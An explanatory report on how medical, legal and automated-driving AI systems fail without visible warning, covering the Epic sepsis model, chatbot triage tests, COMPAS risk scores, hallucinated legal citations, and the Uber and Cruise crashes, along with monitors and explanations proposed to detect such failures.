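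The model's ROC-AUC in Michigan was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore score well by detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning.

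This model is a penalised logistic regression, not a deep network. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small during training. Researchers often treat such models as interpretable because a person can read the weights. This one still missed two thirds of cases without warning, so silent failure is not limited to deep networks.

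The formula was proprietary, however, so the case doesn't show whether reading it would have helped. A hospital analyst could not have learned from the weights how Epic defined sepsis, but might have noticed that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this was partly why the model did poorly. Access to the weights would have been less useful to a nurse looking at a chart with no pop-up.

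The first version's performance varied at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so at worst it did no better than chance. In two Houston emergency departments, Ostermayer and colleagues found a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

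Epic's second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own patients. In the 2026 study, which covered 227,091 visits at four health systems, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at all four. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of cases, and nothing on the screen would have looked different. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

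### Changes over time

A model may also work well when a hospital installs it and get worse later, as patients, equipment or the disease change. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). If one hospital's patients became sicker in the same ways, its alerts would probably become less reliable without any change to the software.

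An imaging model's performance can also vary within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, studied a research model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its ROC-AUC was 0.76 on images from the collection that had supplied its training data, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time may not be the whole explanation. The researchers could see the drop because they had a confirmed diagnosis for every patient. A hospital that uses such a model could miss a similar drop unless its staff keep comparing the outputs with later diagnoses.

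### Emergency triage by chatbot

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives triage advice to the public with no clinician in between. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms. Each answer contained an explanation, one of four levels of urgency and a confidence rating. Three physicians had set the correct levels beforehand.

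Four cases described an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. All four were clear emergencies, but in 33 of 64 answers ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It made no such error in 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, so the misses were concentrated in conditions that are dangerous because of how they may develop.

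The explanations made some of these errors look reasonable. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health described the raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early sign of poor ventilation, but played it down because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". A doctor could have spotted the problem from that explanation, but the intended user, a worried person at home, would have read it as a plausible reason to wait.

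In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the test was more like an exam than a conversation. The prompt required one of four letters, prohibited clarifying questions and told the model to use only the information in the message. The researchers gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, first with the original prompt and then in a patient's own words, asking for either a free-text answer or a single letter. The table shows how many answers sent the patient to an emergency department. Two AI judges classified the free-text answers and sometimes disagreed.

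| Case | ChatGPT Health, original test | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free answer | Six models, single letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
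| Emergencies missed | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free answers counted as misses were less alarming than the 50% figure makes them sound. They typically told the patient to see someone that day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The judges had to classify this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues also report that the physician who audited a sample of answers did not agree with the original study that the asthma case required an emergency department.

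An earlier version of their paper claimed that natural conversation rescues triage performance. They withdrew this broad claim after later results did not support it in general. They also acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

Their objection seriously weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use. The figure comes from only two diagnoses, and 28 of the 33 misses were on an asthma case about which doctors disagree. But the critics didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their objection doesn't rule out a problem with it. Its five ketoacidosis misses all occurred when the patient supplied laboratory results, and the six other models made no errors on that case in any format. The table's comparison also used only the basic version of each case. In a smaller check with all 16 versions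 of the symptom-only cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 7 of 16 asthma answers and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis answers.

A model may also miss an emergency because of how it weighs risks. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a method for getting a model's estimated probability of an emergency separately from its recommendation. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer every patient whose probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it estimates 30% but advises waiting, its threshold is too high, and seeing the estimate would warn the user. But if the model estimates 2% for a real emergency, it has misjudged the patient, and the estimate would only reassure the user.

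In triage, a model's stated confidence has mostly been a poor warning of error. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. *ELICITED* (2026) examined severe errors, in which a model assigned one of the two least urgent of five triage levels to a patient whose record listed one of the two most urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to compare reported at least as much confidence in them as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported less confidence when they made these errors, so stated confidence may be a more useful warning in newer models.

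These tests used written cases or past records, and there is less evidence of harm to actual patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. None of the studies it covered reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that even trained nurses may also misclassify a substantial minority of patients.

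### What a clinician can check

The most useful checks do not share the source of the model's error. A laboratory test for the coronavirus does not depend on the markers at the edge of an X-ray, so it can expose a mistake that a second network trained on the same data might repeat. A radiologist can also check the image, although a screening tool saves her little time if she reads every image herself. For pneumonia, doctors can also check the patient's symptoms, because an abnormal X-ray supports the diagnosis only if the symptoms fit.

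Sepsis is harder to check. Clinicians can order blood cultures and measure lactate, but they first need a reason to suspect sepsis, and they don't get one from the model when it fails to alert them. Singh told University of Michigan IHPI that sepsis is often unclear while it is happening, though it is certain after the fact. His team counted the 1,709 missed cases from records of completed stays. A hospital can use such a count to change the threshold or switch the model off, but that is too late to help any of those patients whose sepsis the staff also missed.

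Patients at home have even fewer ways to check a model's advice. Someone with diabetes who owns a meter can measure her glucose, as some of the free answers in the test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues advised. But someone with asthma who follows advice to see a doctor within 48 hours may discover that the advice was wrong only when her breathing gets worse.

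## How do silent failures arise in law?

A wrong output in law rarely injures anyone physically, but it can make people lose their liberty, a case they should have won or a right they were entitled to. In that sense law is as safety-critical as medicine. The person harmed is often not the one using the tool, as when a defendant serves a sentence set by a judge who read a risk score, or a client loses an argument because their lawyer cited an invented precedent. In the summer of 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, apologised to the High Court because two extradition appeals had involved cases invented by AI, according to a summary of a Guardian investigation by the Ukrainian news site GSMinfo.

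### Risk scores in sentencing and parole

COMPAS is a commercial tool for estimating whether offenders will commit another crime. The American company Northpointe designed it to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment, but some judges and parole boards use it too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains that COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. The scores are based on a comparison with similar offenders, so they do not give the individual's own chance of reoffending.

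*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) uses the term "black box" for any model that is too complicated for a person to understand or whose owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is not a deep network, but it is a black box in this sense because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. Staff type in up to 137 factors by hand, and a score based on a typing error looks like any other score. Later events may not expose the error either. If a parole board keeps a man in prison because his score is wrongly high, he cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

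Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report containing the scores warned that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. The sentences totaled six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

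Loomis appealed, partly because he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required reports to warn judges that the formula was secret, that nobody had validated the tool on the state's population, that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need constant checking as populations change. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Written Description, 2017).

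These warnings may make judges more cautious about COMPAS in general, but they do not help anyone tell which scores are wrong, because every score carries the same warnings.

Glenn Rodríguez's case shows why checking the answers may not be enough. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York parole board denied him release in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in one of the inputs, but he could not show how much the error mattered or persuade anyone to correct it, because he did not know how much weight the formula gave that input. He returned to the board in 2017 with the same score, argued for parole in spite of it, and won.

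Rodríguez had a warning and a clue to the cause, but no way to get the score changed. It is less certain that the error kept him in prison. Rudin and Carlson write that wrong COMPAS data has led to denials of parole, but nobody outside the company could have established that in his case. New York's parole board also refused people for other reasons. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that in 90% of the interviews sampled, the board denied parole at least partly because of the original crime. The board also turned down some people with low COMPAS scores.

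With a simpler model, Rodríguez could have worked out the effect of the error himself. Rudin and Carlson show a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes, and no arrest for anyone aged 26 or over with three or fewer. For younger people with three or fewer, the prediction depends on the number of prior crimes and any juvenile record. A 30-year-old whose file lists four prior crimes instead of three can see that correcting it would reverse the prediction. If the file lists nine instead of eight, he can see that the error makes no difference. Rudin and Carlson say that simple models like this are as accurate as COMPAS.

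Outsiders have also tried to explain COMPAS by imitating it. Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, fitted a linear model to the scores, ages, criminal histories and race of thousands of people. Race still affected the scores in their model after they allowed for age and criminal history, so they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and Carlson object that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, and that the evidence for dependence on race disappears once the analysis allows for this. A defendant who relied on the imitation might therefore have challenged a factor that COMPAS did not use. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding too, but it came from comparing scores with later offences and did not depend on the imitation.

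### Invented and misdescribed authorities

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a language model can produce a convincing citation for a decision that does not exist, because it predicts likely wording. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited six invented decisions, which the airline's lawyers could not find. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers who had cited them and commented that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

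The judge attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then copied its full text into their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer searching their databases could have found the text of a decision that no court had made.

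Looking up a case normally reveals whether it was invented, but is much less useful for finding other kinds of error. The table builds on a list by Hicks and adds two kinds that the UNC Law Library describes.

| Error | Does a lookup expose it? | What else would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The citation leads to no case | Yes | – |
| An invented case name with another case's citation | Only if the user compares the names | Opening the case |
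| An invented quotation from a real case | No | Searching the text of the case |
| A real case that does not support the argument | No | Reading the case carefully |
| A real case that a court has since overturned | No | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
| A needless concession, or a strong argument left out | No | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool checks citations against a database of more than 18 million. She says the tool shows only whether a case exists. Citing a real case that does not support the argument is a more silent failure, because a reader who checks only the case's name, date and court will find nothing wrong.

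Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely used count of AI fabrications in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, given how few cases he has found overall.

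The count covers court decisions, so it includes only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and leaves out fake citations that did not come from AI. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so we cannot calculate an error rate from the count. The decline could also partly reflect a shift to errors that are harder to notice. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports the same fall in cases, along with a legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now extend beyond hallucinations.

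The mix of error types in the record has the same bias. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* relays an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Invented citations are the easiest to catch, so misrepresented cases probably make up more than 26% of the errors that lawyers and litigants file.

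People who represent themselves account for most of the cases, about 60% of those in the United States according to the UNC Law Library. They bear the consequences of their errors and are the least equipped to find them, because commercial citators require a paid subscription and judging whether a decision supports an argument takes legal training. Hicks puts the number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

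Specialist research tools reduce invented citations through retrieval-augmented generation. These tools search a database of real legal documents and pass the most relevant ones to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. The cited documents are therefore more likely to exist, but the model can still misinterpret a document or cite it for a claim it does not support.

Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested such tools in *Hallucination Free?* (2025). They asked products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, just over 200 legal questions, some with a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support its claim. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked 20 such questions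 would get three or four hallucinated answers on average, probably with links to real cases. Some of the questions were deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday work may be lower. The products have also changed since the test.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, ran a test on whole briefs in 2026. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Checking that the cited cases exist would not catch these errors. The summary gives no error rates, and Harvey and the Free Law Project, which supplied data for the test, both have an interest in the subject.

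In *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a federal appeals court discussed an invented quotation from a real case. In late May of that year, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require anyone who files a document to verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can check in seconds that a case exists, but may have to read the whole decision to verify what it says. If she has to do that for every citation, an AI tool saves her less time.

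### Models that predict judgments

Researchers have also trained deep networks to predict how a court will decide. A lawyer could use such a prediction to advise a client whether to sue or settle. If most complaints against one country succeed, a network may learn the shortcut of predicting success from the country's name. It would then predict success with high confidence for a weak complaint against that country, and the client might discover the error only when the court rejected the complaint.

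Vijit Malik and colleagues compared a network's reasons with those of legal experts in *ILDC for CJPE*, a 2021 study of about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India. They removed the final decision from each text and trained networks to predict it. The best network predicted 78% of decisions correctly, while legal experts who read a sample of the cases predicted 94% correctly. The court wrote the texts after it had decided, so predicting a result before the hearing would probably be harder.

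To find out what the network relied on, the researchers hid one part of a text at a time and recorded how far the network's score for the predicted result fell. They treated a passage as important to the prediction if hiding it caused a large drop. These passages differed substantially from the sentences that the experts had marked as reasons for the decision. The network could therefore predict many results correctly from passages that a lawyer would not have chosen as the reasons.

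*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction*, a 2022 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Santosh and colleagues, tried to correct this. The researchers used legal expertise to identify information that helped predict the result but had no legal relevance, and trained the network not to rely on it. The passages most important to the network's predictions then agreed better with those the experts had marked.

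However, experts can differ on which passages matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, a 2023 study of the same court, Shanshan Xu and colleagues asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the important passages and found only weak agreement between them. A network's choices may differ from one expert's but match another's, so a mismatch is worth investigating but doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut.

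### Contesting a decision

In court, the reason for a decision can matter even when the output is right, whereas a doctor may reasonably accept a correct diagnosis from a model whose reasoning she cannot follow. Under the Wisconsin rules set out in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, a judge who relies on a clearly irrelevant or improper factor has misused his discretion, even if the same sentence could have been justified on other grounds. The defendant has to prove that reliance by clear and convincing evidence, which is very difficult if the factor's weight is secret. In a concurring opinion, Abrahamson added that a judge who considers a risk score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That record lets the defendant contest the judge's reasoning, but it does not show how the tool produced the score.

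*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) argues that a useful explanation lets an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the result. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently. Rodríguez needed an answer to the second question. Northpointe could have provided it by rerunning COMPAS with the corrected input, without disclosing any weights.

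Such a rerun would not show whether the formula was sound. A defendant who wants to argue that COMPAS gives too much weight to arrests needs the formula, or at least statistics on how often the tool is wrong. Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues that developers should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal proceedings. Civil courts often order a company to disclose such secrets to the other side, which must keep them confidential, and the *New York Times* article proposes the same arrangement for criminal cases.

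Both remedies help only people who already suspect an error. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that society generally demands an explanation only when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to believe one occurred. In many American lawsuits, the plaintiff must produce some evidence of a mistake before the other side has to explain itself. A silent failure makes this difficult because the score looks normal, so the person harmed may have no evidence. Data protection law and the EU's AI Act create some separate duties to explain, but these do not help a defendant in Wisconsin.

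American law sometimes requires an explanation without evidence of a mistake in the individual case. In jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough. Courts could treat risk scores similarly, so that evidence of frequent errors in a group would entitle each member to have their score explained and rerun.

Even a full explanation of a risk score is of limited use if the law lets nobody override the score. ProPublica reports that a new Louisiana law gives much of the parole board's power to a risk tool called TIGER, which prevents thousands of prisoners from getting early release. The tool relies on factors that prisoners cannot change and does not account for their efforts at rehabilitation. A prisoner there could get an error in his record corrected, but if the record is accurate, he cannot persuade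 the board to release him despite his score, as Rodríguez did.

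## How do silent failures arise in automated driving?

A doctor or judge can review a model's output before acting on it, but an automated car acts on its own outputs many times a second. A person can catch an error only from inside the moving car, from a control room, or afterwards from crash records.

### From sensors to steering

Engineers have usually divided automated driving into stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, and planning software chooses a path that avoids them. Control software then turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking.

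Each stage relies on the output of the one before. If perception labels a pedestrian as a parked car, prediction will estimate that the object stays where it is, planning will choose a path that passes close to it, and control will follow that path precisely. Every stage has processed its input as designed, so none reports a fault.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the head of a company in this field, gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. The robot travels 0.3 metres before its brakes respond and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a 0.2-metre safety margin it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. Its view is blocked, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres, but an outdated map shows the aisle as empty. The planner proposes a shortcut, and no part of the system checks whether the map is still reliable. A filter for harmful instructions passes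 "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the system's records. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

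| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
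| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Without that history, it treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

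At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away. Under the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed about 140 feet to stop, not counting any delay in the brakes. When the system registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 70 feet left.

Even then the system did not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. When the second ended, the crash was still unavoidable within the braking limits. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel almost at the moment of impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds later.

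The operator had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The failure was silent for someone who relied on the system, but the operator could have seen the road for herself through the windscreen.

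A timely alert might also have helped. About 19 minutes earlier, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. An alert when the classification changed 4.2 seconds before impact would have given her slightly more time than that, but a system that alerted her to every such change might do so constantly.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two radars would interfere and that the brakes would receive conflicting commands with no way to prioritize them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact and, even if she did not respond, avoided the collision in 17 variations. In the other three, the car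 would have hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph. The operator could have acted on the warning even though the system would not have given a reason for it.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from two reports that Cruise commissioned from a law firm and an engineering consultancy. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

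On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to a Cruise automated car because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Nearly two seconds before that impact, the Cruise software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. A camera on the Cruise car recorded the impact. The software then lost track of the woman and identified her only intermittently.

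The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The engineering report found that the car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately, but the software ordered braking about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

According to recall documents from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, one part of the software detected collisions and decided whether the car should then pull over or stay put. It registered a side impact, so the car set off again to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. The car dragged the woman some 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs, but neither classified nor tracked them.

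The car stopped because the body of the woman underneath was holding it back and one wheel spun abnormally. The software treated this as a problem with the car's motion and did not identify a person underneath. Its alarm still limited the harm, because the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The engineering consultancy found no hardware or software failure, meaning that nothing had broken. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles because it could cause a car to move after a crash when it should have stayed still (NHTSA, 2023). The software dated back to October 2021, so cars had been driving with the flaw for up to two years before this crash exposed it.

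### Seconds, minutes and months

A driver who has to react within seconds can respond to an alarm but has little time to read an explanation. A heat map or a list of influential features would take her eyes off the road just when she needed to watch it. Yang and Wang prefer a separate runtime monitor to attributions, and such a monitor can sound an alarm or trigger the brakes directly.

Yang and Wang tested their monitor in a driving simulator. The monitor checked only whether the detector's confidence stayed above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames for any object it had classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. In 100 scenes with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the monitor caught 29 of the 31 silent failures they counted. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, although with so few scenes the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

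The detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used the monitor's own rule to decide what counted as a failure. In both failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor would have missed the woman in Tempe for the same reason, since Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that no pedestrian may be labelled a statue, but the car can apply that rule only if it recognises the pedestrian, which it failed to do in these cases.

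A remote operator may have minutes to respond if the car waits. Cruise's remote contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if they block traffic.

It is less clear what the remote staff understood. They told the law firm's investigators that they had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and Koopman thinks they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classed it as minor, based on information from the remote staff. An engineer's message at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, was the first to state clearly that the car had dragged the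 woman. Even a short note that the software had lost track of a pedestrian just before the impact would have given the incident team a useful clue.

Some of the later silence came from Cruise's staff. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to play a video of the whole crash and let officials ask questions, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the initial meetings with regulators. According to a statement by Cruise, California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because of this omission.

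Investigators and engineers have months to study a failure, so they can make the most use of an explanation for it. The NTSB adopted its Tempe report 20 months after the crash. Uber's records showed how the software had classified the woman and the path it predicted for her, so investigators could trace the error to the tracking history the software had discarded. Uber changed the software to keep that history when an object's classification changed. It also allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and made Volvo's safety systems available while Uber's own system was driving.

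### Networks that write out their reasoning

Some newer cars use a single network to plan a path from camera images. The network might not produce a separate list of objects, so an investigator may find no entry such as "bicycle". Vision-language-action models partly make up for this by outputting a short reason with each path, such as "slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking".

In *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), two NVIDIA researchers tested whether changes in these reasons could be used to detect a bad path. They ran the Alpamayo R1 model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, once with clean images and once with each of eight artificial disturbances: four strengths of visual noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening. Each path covered the next 6.4 seconds. The path deviated from the clean one by an average of 4.1 metres when the written reason stayed exactly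 the same, and 21.8 metres when any word changed.

The paper calculates the deviation as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points, so a deviation of 21.8 metres does not mean that the car would have been 21.8 metres off course. If the gap were the same at every point, the deviation would be eight times that gap, so 21.8 metres would correspond to about 2.7 metres per point and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. A different path may also be just as safe. Under the heaviest noise, the model's average distance from the path the recorded car took rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

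Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated any change in the written reason as an alarm, and any deviation above 5 metres (about 0.6 metres per point) as unsafe. The alarm caught 65% of the unsafe cases and went off in 10% of the others. Under the mildest image noise, it caught 79%, with false alarms in 4%. It was least reliable under the heaviest noise, where it caught 63%, with false alarms in 27%.

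The warning came from the change in wording, and the new wording could itself be misleading. In one scene, the model wrote that it should keep its distance from the vehicle ahead when given the clean image, but that nothing nearby needed attention when given the disturbed one. A passenger who saw only the second statement would have found it reassuring. The model also produced phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" in equally confident wording for disturbed and clean images.

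The alarm cannot yet work on the road, because a car driving through fog has no clean copy of the image to compare with. The researchers suggest comparing the reasons for consecutive video frames, or training a small model to recognise reasons that accompany large deviations. The driving model would also have to be much faster, because it took between 8 and 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre chip, longer than the 6.4 seconds its path covered.

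### What safety standards ask of an explanation

An explanation that is no use as an alarm may still serve as evidence for engineers. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, June 2026) examined what kinds of evidence safety standards require and which explanation methods can produce them. It started from three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publications and one set of guidance.

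| Publication | Subject | What the study takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Functional safety of road vehicles | The stages of safety work, such as identifying hazards |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in systems that work as designed | A list of conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, the size of their effects, and whether each condition was already known |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | A chain of causes leading to an AI error, with root causes separated from symptoms |
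| AMLAS (2021) | Guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems | Warning signals during operation, and the location of the fault after an incident |

ISO 21448 fits the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco best, because the cars were unsafe although nothing in them had broken.

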